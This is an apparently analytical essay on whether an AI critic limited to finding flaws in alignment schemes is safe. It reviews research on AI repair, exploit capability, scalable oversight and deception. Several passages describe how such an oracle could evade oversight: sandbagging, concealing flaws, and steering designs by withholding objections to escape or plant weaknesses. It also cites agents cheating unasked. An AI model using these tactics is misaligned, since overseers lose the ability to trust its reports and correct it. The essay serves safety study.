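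Petri and the AuditBench investigator look for bad behaviour and leave people to decide what to do about it. Other systems also attempt repairs. *EvalRx* (2026) presents an agent that looks for patterns in a model's mistakes on a fixed set of test cases with known answers. The agent chooses a test for each suspected cause before seeing the result, and tries a repair only if the test supports that cause. It keeps the repair only if the model also improves on new data, and then checks the new version for other failures.

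In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model repaired small neural networks that decide whether a medical request can go to automated planning or needs to be escalated. It edited the networks' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and removed all 16 detected flaws. In 14 cases, the edit spoiled no correct decisions in a test of about 420,000 requests. The other two edits spoiled 2 and 18. But under a further condition, some of the repaired networks sent every request to automated planning, including the ones that needed escalation.

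Fixing a failure can even be easier than detecting it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested programs that AI agents had written with built-in checks to warn of failures. When their environment changed, many failed without raising an alarm. The experimenters then brought back the agent that had written the program, without telling it what had changed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired 69 of 77 of these unnoticed failures in the video game Seaquest, all 37 in a task about adjusting computing capacity, and all 55 in AppWorld, a third test environment. It was just as good at repairing failures its checks had missed as ones they had caught.

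These numbers make repair look somewhat easier than it was. The experimenters called Codex only after a failure, so the call hinted that something was wrong. They also left out a change to Seaquest that made every program fail. If they had counted it as 40 unrepaired failures, the share of all Seaquest failures that Codex's checks missed and Codex then repaired would have fallen from 64% to 47%.

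The critic proposal relies on the AI to find flaws and on people to do the harder work of repairing them. Codex could usually repair these programs but often didn't notice that they needed repair. A critic good enough to notice such failures might therefore be able to repair them too, even if people allowed it only to report them. In the vault problem, by contrast, the researchers could always find a flaw but never a complete repair. Codex only had to make one program work again in one changed environment, where an evaluator could measure the result. A repair to a vault scheme had to work in every plausible case and couldn't be tested that way.

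### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Aligning a very powerful AI is more like the vault problem than like repairing a video-game program. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything.

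Some alignment researchers worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable one. People can't safely release the more capable model to find out whether it does something catastrophic, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. Checking a mathematical proof is less of a concern because experts reliably agree on the result.

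Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognize the test from the filename. Agents can also produce research faster than people can carefully review it.

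Mistakes can also come from combining results that are each correct. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and even after seeing the results there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 10%, because 20% of 50% is 10% and the case where the theory is right adds very little. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents will make this problem worse, because agents that share weights, training data and training methods will tend to be wrong about the same things.

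Their paper makes an argument without testing it in an experiment, and they acknowledge that many errors current models make are fairly easy to catch. They also don't think the problem is impossible to solve. Agents might learn good judgement from easier tasks, or people might break a difficult judgement into parts they can check. But they think both approaches still have serious gaps.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument, and their results don't contradict it. They say they chose their ten failures partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than people's open-ended judgement, to tell whether a repair worked. But people still have to judge whether doing well on those benchmarks means a model is safe to use.

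### A designer and a critic built from the same model

Some developers might try to avoid these mistakes by having one copy of a model design alignment schemes and another criticise them. Suppose the soundness of a scheme can depend on any of 100 facts about training, people and computers, and the model is wrong about ten of them. The designer avoids the flaws it understands, so any flaws left in its schemes come from those ten facts. The critic is wrong about the same ten facts, so it misses all of these flaws, even though it would catch 90% of the flaws in a test where developers planted them evenly across the 100 facts.

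This is an extreme example. A model can also make careless mistakes that another copy would notice, and a critic that can run experiments might discover that one of its beliefs is false. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating by agents built on the same model, so copies with the same weights can catch some of what the others do wrong. But those reviewers knew what they were looking for and could read the agents' reasoning. A critic looking for a mistaken assumption in a scheme might miss it because the critic shares that assumption.

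Using a critic model from another company would help only if its factual errors differed from the designer model's, which is doubtful if both were trained on the same papers. Developers could check by giving the critic schemes that the designer wrote and rated as sound, but in which people later found flaws. That would be a better test than planting flaws at random.

The original proposal has an advantage here because people write the schemes. An AI that thinks differently from people may make mistakes that are hard for them to spot, but it may also notice things they have overlooked. This advantage shrinks if the builders use the same model to develop their ideas. If the engineers in the backup example had asked a copy of the oracle to help draft their scheme, the copy might have persuaded them of an assumption that the oracle would later fail to question.

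## When skill at finding weaknesses in oversight becomes a danger

If the oracle doesn't share the engineers' blind spots, and finds weaknesses in their oversight that they would never have noticed, then both the oracle and anyone who reads its reports will know about them. But an AI that only knows a weakness still has several steps to take before it can evade oversight.

### The steps from knowledge to evasion

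1. The AI recognises the weakness when it reads a description of the oversight. Finding such weaknesses is the whole job of a breaker-only oracle, so a good one can already do this.

2. It knows that the weakness applies to its own situation. The oracle in the backup example reported that raters reward whatever looks true. People also judge the oracle's own answers, and it may have learned to answer from similar scores. It could work this out from general knowledge of how companies train models, even if the engineers never mentioned it.

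3. It can act on the weakness. This depends on access and tools. The oracle can't touch a backup, but it can leave a flaw out of its answer or make a poor objection sound convincing. An agent that runs the company's machines could do much more with the same knowledge.

4. It stays undetected. Fooling a rater once is easier than keeping months of records consistent with a lie, particularly if the AI doesn't know what other checks people run. Silence is an exception, because an oracle that conceals a flaw looks just like one that missed it.

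5. It is disposed to try. Skill doesn't supply a motive, and most locksmiths could burgle their neighbours but don't. However, people can't easily tell an AI's motives from its answers, and some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study cheated although nobody had asked them to.

A breaker-only oracle can therefore recognise weaknesses, because it is built to find them, and it can probably work out which ones exist in its own oversight. Where people deploy it mostly determines how far it could exploit them, and its training determines whether it would try.

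To see how the steps combine, suppose an AI has a 90% chance of recognising a weakness. If it does, it has a 50% chance of seeing that the weakness applies to itself, then a 20% chance of being able to act on it, a 50% chance of being able to do so undetected, and a 10% chance of wanting to. The chance of evasion is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0045,

or 0.45%. If training as a critic had raised the chance of recognition from 30% to 90%, it would have tripled the risk. Giving the same model an agent's tools, so that it could always act, would multiply the risk by five, to 2.25%.

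These numbers are illustrative and assume that practice at criticism improves only recognition. If it also made the AI better at understanding its own situation and avoiding detection, the risk would grow faster. For example, doubling the chance of success at three of the steps would multiply the risk by eight. The risk therefore depends partly on whether these abilities improve together in practice.

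### Finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws

Software security has the best measurements, because researchers have scored AI agents separately on finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting. One flaw let a customer of an online service delete another customer's project, because the program never checked whose project it was.

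Each flaw was the basis for three tasks. In Detect, an agent received the code without any hint and had to find a flaw and prove it by writing a program that exploited it. A submission usually counted if it worked on the flawed software and failed on a repaired version. In Exploit, the agent also received a description of the flaw and had to cause specified damage, such as deleting a project. In Patch, it received a description and had to change the code so that a known exploit stopped working while the rest of the software still passed its tests.

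Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, giving each up to three attempts at each task. Three used a coding tool, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other five were custom-built and could only type commands into a terminal.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
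| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

No agent succeeded on more than 5 of the 40 Detect tasks, but when given a description of the flaw, the agents exploited between 13 and 27. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents only the general type of weakness to look for, the total reward money for the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

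This matters for the critic proposal because a breaker produces a description of a flaw. A good counterexample could save an attacker most of the work, at least if attacking an oversight scheme is like attacking software. It could save a defender just as much work. The agents repaired between 14 and 36 of the 40 flaws when they were given a description.

Exploiting and patching also seem to draw on much the same ability. Among the five custom agents, which all had the same tools, scores on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.8, though five agents are too few to prove much.

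Across all eight agents the correlation falls to about 0.1, because the tools strongly affect the results. The model o3-high patched 36 flaws using Codex CLI but only 14 using the custom agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched more flaws using Claude Code than using the custom agent (35 versus 24), but exploited fewer (23 versus 27). Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for editing code help with repairs and may not help with exploits. If so, developers can partly control whether their tools favour repairs or exploits, even if they can't separate the two skills inside the model.

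Willingness also affected the results. Running in Codex CLI, o3-high refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time. The same model refused 0.37% of the time in the custom agent, whose instructions described it as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, and its willingness to use it seems to have depended largely on how people presented the work.

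The Patch scores probably overstate the agents' skill at repair. Each repair only had to stop one known exploit, so it could pass even if it left another way in. The builder who answers each counterexample by adding one more line to a table has the same problem.

### A contest that rewarded repairs

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that secure software automatically. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), or 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

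Finding and repairing flaws therefore improved together, as one might expect in a contest whose scoring favoured quick, accurate patches. Teams had to prove that a flaw was real, but exploiting it earned no separate score, so the results can't show whether skill at attack rose as well. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, saw evidence that finding a flaw might help a system write the patch. If this is right, a critic would learn part of what it needs for a repair while looking for the flaw, which also bears on the doubt about whether it could design a sound scheme.

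The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. They kept looking after the final, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of a paid search in March the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

### When exploiting catches up with finding

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that assessment was out of date within a month. It might have encouraged people who wanted a critic that could find weaknesses but not exploit them.

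Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Opus 4.6 with a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. They gave both models Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

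Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit the flaws it finds. They attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model much better at repairing flaws. The Firefox experiment measured only exploits, so it doesn't show how much repairing improved. But it does show that a new model can gain the ability to exploit what it finds, even if the previous model lacked it and nobody was aiming for it. Developers who rely on a model lacking this ability would have to test for it again in every new model.

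Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. It found a serious one in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

People can also use an AI's skill at finding weaknesses. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight, and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. An AI that only describes weaknesses in oversight could similarly help a person who has the access and motive it lacks.

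### Where software is a poor guide

These security tests measure how well an AI can recognise a weakness and act on it, but they mostly leave out the other steps. The agents in BountyBench had instructions to attack, worked on copies of the software and could try up to three times, and nobody was watching for suspicious activity. An AI under real oversight might have only one attempt and no copy to practise on, and a failed attempt could alert its overseers. A high score for exploiting software may therefore make a model seem closer to evading oversight than it is.

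In other respects, the comparison with software may make the defenders' job look too easy. All 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported to Mozilla were real, partly because a standard tool can tell a real memory error from an imagined one. No such tool exists for most objections to an alignment scheme. A software company can also test a repair and copy it to every machine. The engineers in the backup example can give their raters better tools or a different procedure, but they can't directly make the raters notice half-finished files.

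Weaknesses in oversight are also often a matter of degree. A program either checks who owns a project or it doesn't, but a team of reviewers might miss a certain kind of false report 30% of the time. Such a weakness is less reliable for an AI trying to exploit it, and people have more difficulty confirming that they have fixed it.

Unlike a software company facing an attacker, the overseers of an AI can retrain the system they are worried about or switch it off. But retraining relies on the same tests and raters that the AI has been studying, so an AI that could fool them might keep its original aims.

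### Whether people who catch lies also tell them well

Evading human oversight often requires deceiving people, whereas exploiting a program usually doesn't. Psychologists have tested whether people who are good at catching lies are also good at telling them. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, had 51 adults play a lying game, mostly in groups of five strangers. The players first filled in a survey of their opinions on questions such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. In each round, a card told one player to argue for their real opinion or for its opposite. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others judged whether it was a lie. The most believable speaker and the best judge each won £50.

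To score the judges, Wright and colleagues used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of lies that a judge labels as lies, F is the share of true statements that the judge labels as lies, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A judge who labels 60% of the lies and 50% of the true statements as lies scores about 0.25, close to the experiment's average. A suspicious judge who labels 80% of each as lies scores zero, because the judge isn't telling them apart. Wright and colleagues calculated the same measure for each speaker. A low score there means that the others could hardly tell the speaker's lies from the truth.

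The better judges also tended to be harder to catch as speakers. The correlation between how well players judged and how easily they were caught was −0.35, so one skill accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. With 51 players the estimate is rough, and the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.08 and −0.57. Neither skill was related to IQ, although only 31 of the players took the IQ test.

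The same laboratory found a stronger link in a second experiment. In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) tested 75 people and found a correlation of −0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation. They also mention two earlier studies by other researchers that found no link, though the liars and judges in those studies did not interact. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which good liars from the general public were better at detecting lies, but good liars in prison were not.

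The link between skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception seems real in some groups and absent in others, which would be odd if one skill simply required the other. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) tentatively suggest that the link comes from practice. People may build up a rough model of how deception works through everyday life, and use it both to judge others and to control their own behaviour.

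If that is right, it is the closest this research comes to the worry about the oracle, because a good model of what overseers believe would help an AI both to criticise their methods and to fool them. But every player in these experiments had spent a lifetime both telling and hearing lies. A breaker-only oracle would have practised only detection, and the results don't show whether that alone would make someone a better liar.

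### Models as overseer and as overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both skills by having language models play four games against each other. They gave each model two ratings, like those used in programming contests, one for its play as the overseer and one for its play as the system under oversight. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

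| Game | The overseer's task | The opponent's task | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a killer among them | Avoid suspicion | Both roles improve, the overseer's faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Win the judge over | Only the overseer's role improves |
| Code inspection | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Hide it there | Both roles improve, the opponent's faster |
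| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Play that AI | Only the overseer's role improves |

More capable models were better overseers in all four games, but better at defeating oversight in only two. The code inspection result is also less alarming than it looks, because more capable models did better at hiding behaviour mainly by producing altered programs that still worked. Among the programs that worked, those by more capable models were no more likely to fool the inspector.

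Engels and colleagues didn't measure whether skill as an overseer leads to skill at defeating oversight. In two games, ratings for both skills rose with general ability, which alone might explain any link between them. In people, however, Wright and colleagues found that the two skills went together but neither was related to IQ.

Other reasons for caution are that the models deceived only because they were instructed to, and that the wargame was a story in which another model decided what happened. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame, so it has no rating there. This is another case in which a model's disposition prevented a test from measuring its ability.

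The gap in ability between an AI and its overseer may matter more than how skill at criticism relates to skill at evasion. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability, even if people could use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The estimate was about 52% in Debate, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing, and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. A critic far more capable than the people and systems watching it could therefore be hard to oversee, even if practice at criticism had not made it better at evasion.

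A more direct test would train one group of models to find weaknesses in oversight, give a similar group the same amount of other training, and then compare how well the two groups evade oversight. None of these experiments did this, so for now the evidence better supports a link through general ability than a special link between finding weaknesses in oversight and evading it.

### What developers count as dangerous

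Two large AI companies have written rules about models that could undermine oversight. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, meaning OpenAI studies it but has not set formal risk thresholds for it. The category covers a model's ability and propensity to act against safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that monitor it.

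The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two levels for a model's ability to reason about how to reach its goals. A model reaches the lower level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra precautions, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

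Google DeepMind's levels depend on ability, so a model could reach one without ever trying to evade anything. OpenAI's definition also includes the disposition to try. Neither company treats skill at criticism as a danger by itself. But a model that excels at finding weaknesses in oversight has already shown part of what stealth requires, so a developer would need good evidence that it lacked the rest.

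### Whether defenders can get there first

People often answer the worry about evasion by saying that defenders can use the same skill to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that find flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now rely on them to secure important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models to favour defenders too in the long run, though they think attackers could gain in the short run if AI companies release such models carelessly.

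Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it first offered Mythos Preview to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The project now has three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work.

The reply is good if defenders receive the finding, can repair the weakness, and do so before anyone exploits it. Each condition is harder to meet for oversight than for software.

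Defenders may not learn of every weakness an oracle finds. Someone who runs a fuzzer sees every crash it produces, but an oracle knows about each weakness first and can choose which ones to report. If it reported 19 and concealed a twentieth, it would look extremely helpful, and the engineers might trust their oversight more after making the 19 repairs. The argument that finding weaknesses helps defenders is therefore weakest for an AI that wants to evade oversight.

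A repair may not exist. The agents in BountyBench repaired up to 90% of the flaws they received, but the Alignment Research Center could find a flaw in every proposal for the vault and no complete repair for any of them. In such cases, defenders can still stop relying on the oversight where it fails. If the engineers couldn't find a way to check some of the model's overnight reports, they could give those jobs back to people. They would lose some of the benefit of using the model, but they would know which jobs to reassign only because of the oracle's answers.

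The current evidence from software is least reassuring about how long it takes to fix flaws. When Carlini and colleagues published their assessment, the owners of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Writing the patches may not be the main difficulty, since teams in the final of DARPA's competition submitted theirs in 45 minutes on average. Anthropic has professional reviewers confirm the most serious flaws before it reports them, to avoid flooding the software's maintainers. The maintainers must then write and test a repair, and every user has to install it.

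Suppose that somebody else has a 2% chance each day of discovering the same weakness. If a repair takes 30 days, the chance that they discover it first is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

If a repair takes three days, the chance is about 6%. A breaker that finds weaknesses ten times as fast doesn't shorten the repair time, and may lengthen it by giving people more reports than they can handle.

Reporting a weakness can also help others exploit it. Mythos Preview built exploits for flaws that were public but that many users had not yet patched, and the agents in BountyBench did far better when given a description of the flaw. If the engineers published the oracle's counterexample about backups, other companies could repair their own schemes. But the text might also end up in the training data of later models, including some used by companies that had never changed how their raters check reports.

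An AI company controls one deadline that a software company doesn't. Attackers can exploit a browser flaw as soon as they learn of it, but a new AI model can't exploit a weakness in its overseers' checks on the overnight jobs until they give it those jobs. The company can therefore take as long as it needs to repair the weaknesses it knows about before assigning the jobs. Waiting can't help with weaknesses that nobody has reported, and a company whose competitors are about to release a similar model may not be willing to wait.

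## How safe an oracle limited to criticism remains

A breaker-only oracle could do harm in two ways. It might act directly, if it got around its restrictions or someone gave it tools, or its permitted answers might cause harm through the people who act on them. Cutting the oracle off from the network doesn't prevent the second kind of harm, because people have to read its answers for it to be useful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar distinction, calling oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that can act freely but still "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps and social engineering or become dependent on the system.

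The safety case rests on four premises. The first two are that a critic can be weak and that it can't use the weaknesses it knows about, which would mainly limit what the system itself could do. The others concern the effects of its answers, which would be limited if people can check them and the critic has little influence over what people build. How far each premise holds depends partly on whether finding hard flaws requires the understanding needed to design a sound scheme.

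### Whether a useful critic can be too weak to be dangerous

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a "sweet spot" in which people can get a lot of useful safety work out of AI systems that can't do catastrophic harm, including through that work. An AI may be unable to do such harm because it is weak or because people have closed off its options, for instance by making sure it can't copy itself to outside computers.

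Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If he is right, AI will be able to do this research by the time it can take control. But it could gain both abilities at once, leaving people no time to use the research safely.

In a comment on johnswentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a reader called aysja wrote that plans to outsource alignment research need an AI smart enough to solve new scientific problems but not smart enough to deceive people successfully. Aysja wasn't sure that any level of ability meets both conditions.

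The doubt is more serious for alignment than for most sciences. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's objection that an AI working on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would also help it overpower people. An AI that studies the goals of AI systems may notice that its own goals differ from its developers'. If a safe level of capability did exist, companies competing to build more capable models might pass it within months.

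Carlsmith replies that the training data of today's leading models already covers all these subjects, so using the models for alignment research adds only a little risk. He also doubts that the research requires an AI with long-term goals of its own, since an AI could work on short tasks with near-term targets. Criticism fits this approach because finding one flaw in one scheme is a short task.

Asking an AI only for criticism widens the sweet spot, the range of ability in which it is useful but can't yet overpower people, only if useful criticism takes less ability than designing sound schemes. Suppose that, on a scale of general ability, an AI can design sound schemes at 95 and overpower people at 100. If finding the hard flaws takes as much understanding as designing a scheme, useful criticism also starts at about 95, and the restriction gains almost nothing. If useful criticism starts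 at 70, the range is 30 points wide instead of 5. With progress of ten points a year, people would have three years to use the critic instead of six months.

Both ends of that gap can move, however. A critic studies how overseers go wrong, and if this made it dangerous at 80, the gap would shrink to 10 points. Every repair also makes the next flaw harder to find, so a critic at 70 that was useful for first drafts might be little help once builders had fixed the easy flaws.

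Some criticism needs very little ability. In the same discussion, the reader DirectedEvolution gave ChatGPT the vault problem and asked for solutions, then for ways an AI might defeat them. ChatGPT's answers included tampering with the sensors and giving misleading explanations of the AI's actions. These were real weaknesses, but DirectedEvolution acknowledged that none of them was new.

The premise that criticism takes less ability than design therefore holds for first drafts. For flaws that have survived many rounds of review, it holds only if finding them doesn't require a designer's understanding. Even then, developers would have to build a narrow critic on purpose, because a company that used its best general model as the critic would also get that model's other abilities.

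### What people can check

The outsourcing essay, which John Wentworth wrote as johnswentworth, opens with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the client's position.

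Such a client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell an expert from a confident impostor. The client also doesn't notice when the work has gone wrong, so trial and error doesn't help. For example, a client might ask a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the model's plan. The client's inspection tools show no sign of deception, so the client trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would usually follow such a question, without evaluating the plan.

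Wentworth lists several ways of getting an AI to solve alignment. In one, a model proposes schemes, another model looks for flaws in them and a person judges the debate. He thinks none of these approaches deals with the ignorance of the client who asks for the solution, which he expects to be the main obstacle.

One reader, Jonathan Paulson, thought this proved too much. He pointed out that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, yet Apple makes them, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Another reader gave the example of clients who check new software by clicking around in it. Wentworth answered that reader by describing his uncle, who works in the septic business and paid someone to write a simple app to track customers. His uncle can see that the app is slow and buggy, but he couldn't identify a competent programmer and probably doesn't realise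 how much better the app could be.

Suppose a critic had told the uncle that the app deletes a customer's phone number whenever he changes their address. He could have checked this in a minute, without knowing how to program or trusting the critic. Judging the whole app would have been harder, because he would have had to think of everything that might be wrong with it himself.

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging work by examining it and judging it by what you know about how it was produced. Most judgements use both. An investigator believes a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, but a superintelligence could do so easily. Checking a pair of prime factors is one of the few exceptions, because anyone can multiply them, whoever supplied them.

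The engineers can largely check the backup counterexample themselves, by staging a failed backup and comparing the scores. They can't do the same with an objection about how some future model might hide its knowledge. Carlsmith counts criticism of alignment approaches that nobody can test yet as "conceptual research", which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record at this. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or Christiano, although both were honest.

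Tor Økland Barstad, another reader of the essay, suggests finding out when people's judgement is too weak to rely on by testing whether AIs can convince them of contradictory claims. For example, one AI might argue that a reporter in the vault could hide messages in its answers, and another that it couldn't. If people believe whichever argument they hear, their acceptance of an objection of this kind is very weak evidence that the objection is correct.

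Even a perfect critic can't help people who ask it to check the wrong claim. If the engineers had claimed only that raters would like the model's reports, the oracle might have found no flaw, even though the model lied about failed backups. Telling them to want something else would be advice, which the proposal doesn't allow.

Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about alignment before they try to outsource it. Steven Byrnes objected that if people can't recognise a good idea, alignment research by humans will fail too. Wentworth replied that people who want to outsource the problem usually haven't tried to understand it very deeply. The critic proposal has an advantage here because people have to write the schemes, which makes it hard to avoid studying the problem.

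If the oracle leaves out a flaw, people have nothing to check. They know only how often it has caught flaws before. As the earlier calculation showed, a scheme can pass a good critic and still have a substantial chance of being flawed. Carlsmith calls deliberately withholding good work "sandbagging" and notes that it remains a problem even if people can reliably tell good work from bad.

An oracle can also omit something important without intending harm. In the discussion of Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a reader, Gwern, imagined an oracle that writes a plan to cure cancer. People study the plan dozens of times and find nothing suspicious. But the plan omits setting a password on a database, so strangers get in within hours and copy the oracle. Fischer answered that ordinary precautions would prevent this, such as keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. Similarly,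 if engineers asked a critic only whether raters would reward honest reports, it might not mention that the model could edit its own scores.

People can still check a reported flaw if they can reproduce it, however capable the critic is. If they can judge an objection only by argument, a more capable critic is a greater risk because it can argue better for a false objection. Its failure to report a flaw is also harder to interpret. A weak critic mostly misses flaws by accident, but one with a designer's understanding could leave out a flaw because it knew what that flaw would allow.

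### Steering by objection

An oracle that never proposes anything can still choose a design. Suppose the engineers face ten yes-or-no decisions about their scheme, such as whether raters open the files and whether two raters score each report. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible schemes. If the oracle objects to 1,023 of them and the engineers build the one that is left, it has made a choice of

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

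It would have had exactly the same choice if they had asked it to pick a scheme from a list.

The oracle can steer engineers to one of 1,024 schemes with ten objections, without reporting on each of the other 1,023 separately. If it shows that raters who never open the files will miss a bad backup, the engineers can drop 512 schemes at once. Nine more objections, each ruling out half of the remaining schemes, leave only one. All ten objections might be true, and the engineers would see the oracle only as an unusually helpful critic.

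The oracle can choose the design only if three conditions hold. There must be many candidates, since choosing among four schemes gives the oracle only two bits of control over the design. The oracle must be able to report a real flaw or a convincing objection against every candidate except the one it chooses. And people must build whichever candidate survives.

Careful checking weakens the second condition but doesn't remove it. If people test every objection and are never fooled, the oracle can't eliminate a sound scheme, but it can still withhold its objections to a flawed one. Suppose one of the 1,024 schemes is sound. The oracle could truthfully object to 1,022 of the flawed schemes, leaving the engineers with the sound one and the flawed one it prefers. If they chose at random, they would build the flawed one half the time.

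If none of the schemes is sound, the oracle has a true objection to each and can choose which one survives by withholding its objection to that one. Nobody has found a sound scheme for the vault problem, so this may be the usual situation for the hardest alignment problems. Requiring the oracle to report only real flaws would then not limit which scheme it could choose.

People have more control over the third condition. Before building a scheme, they can require a positive argument that it is safe, rather than accepting that the oracle has stopped objecting. The oracle's objections alone could then stop a project but couldn't get a bad scheme built. The oracle could still influence which arguments people wrote by choosing which mistakes to point out.

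Written objections influence a design much more than bare verdicts do. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) improves prompts, code and molecules by keeping an evaluator's detailed comments instead of reducing them to which of two versions is better. That verdict would provide only one bit of information, while a comment can show what to change. If the oracle tells engineers only that their scheme fails, they have to guess why, but if it tells them that raters never see the files, they will probably show raters the files. The same detail that makes an honest critic useful would help a dishonest one steer the design.

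Counting bits shows how many options the oracle can choose between, but not how much the choice matters. Gwern gives the example of a plan that could use either of two common databases, one of which used to come with a default password. An oracle that wanted to escape could use a single bit to pick that database and give only true reasons for preferring it. Another reader replied that this works only if the oracle is free to choose that particular bit, and that Fischer's method wouldn't normally allow it.

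A weak critic can steer people too, without intending to. If it knows a lot about raters and little about training, it will object mostly to schemes that depend on raters. The schemes that survive will depend more on training, where the critic misses flaws. This casts doubt on the premise that a critic has little influence, even if finding flaws doesn't require the understanding needed to design a scheme. An oracle that has that understanding could also predict which scheme would survive its objections and how the resulting system would behave.

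### Keeping knowledge away from action

The premise that knowing a weakness is different from being able to use it is most plausible while the oracle stays confined. An oracle with no tools, and no job in which the weakness arises, can't take most of the steps needed to evade oversight, even if it understands the scheme as well as a designer would. But the confinement depends on how people deploy the model. If a company later has the same model maintain its computers, the model will still know about the weakness.

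An oracle can also do harm without leaving its box. If it conceals a flaw in an alignment scheme and people use the scheme to build a new AI system, that system will have the flaw. The oracle would gain from this only if the new system shared its aims or was inclined to reward it.

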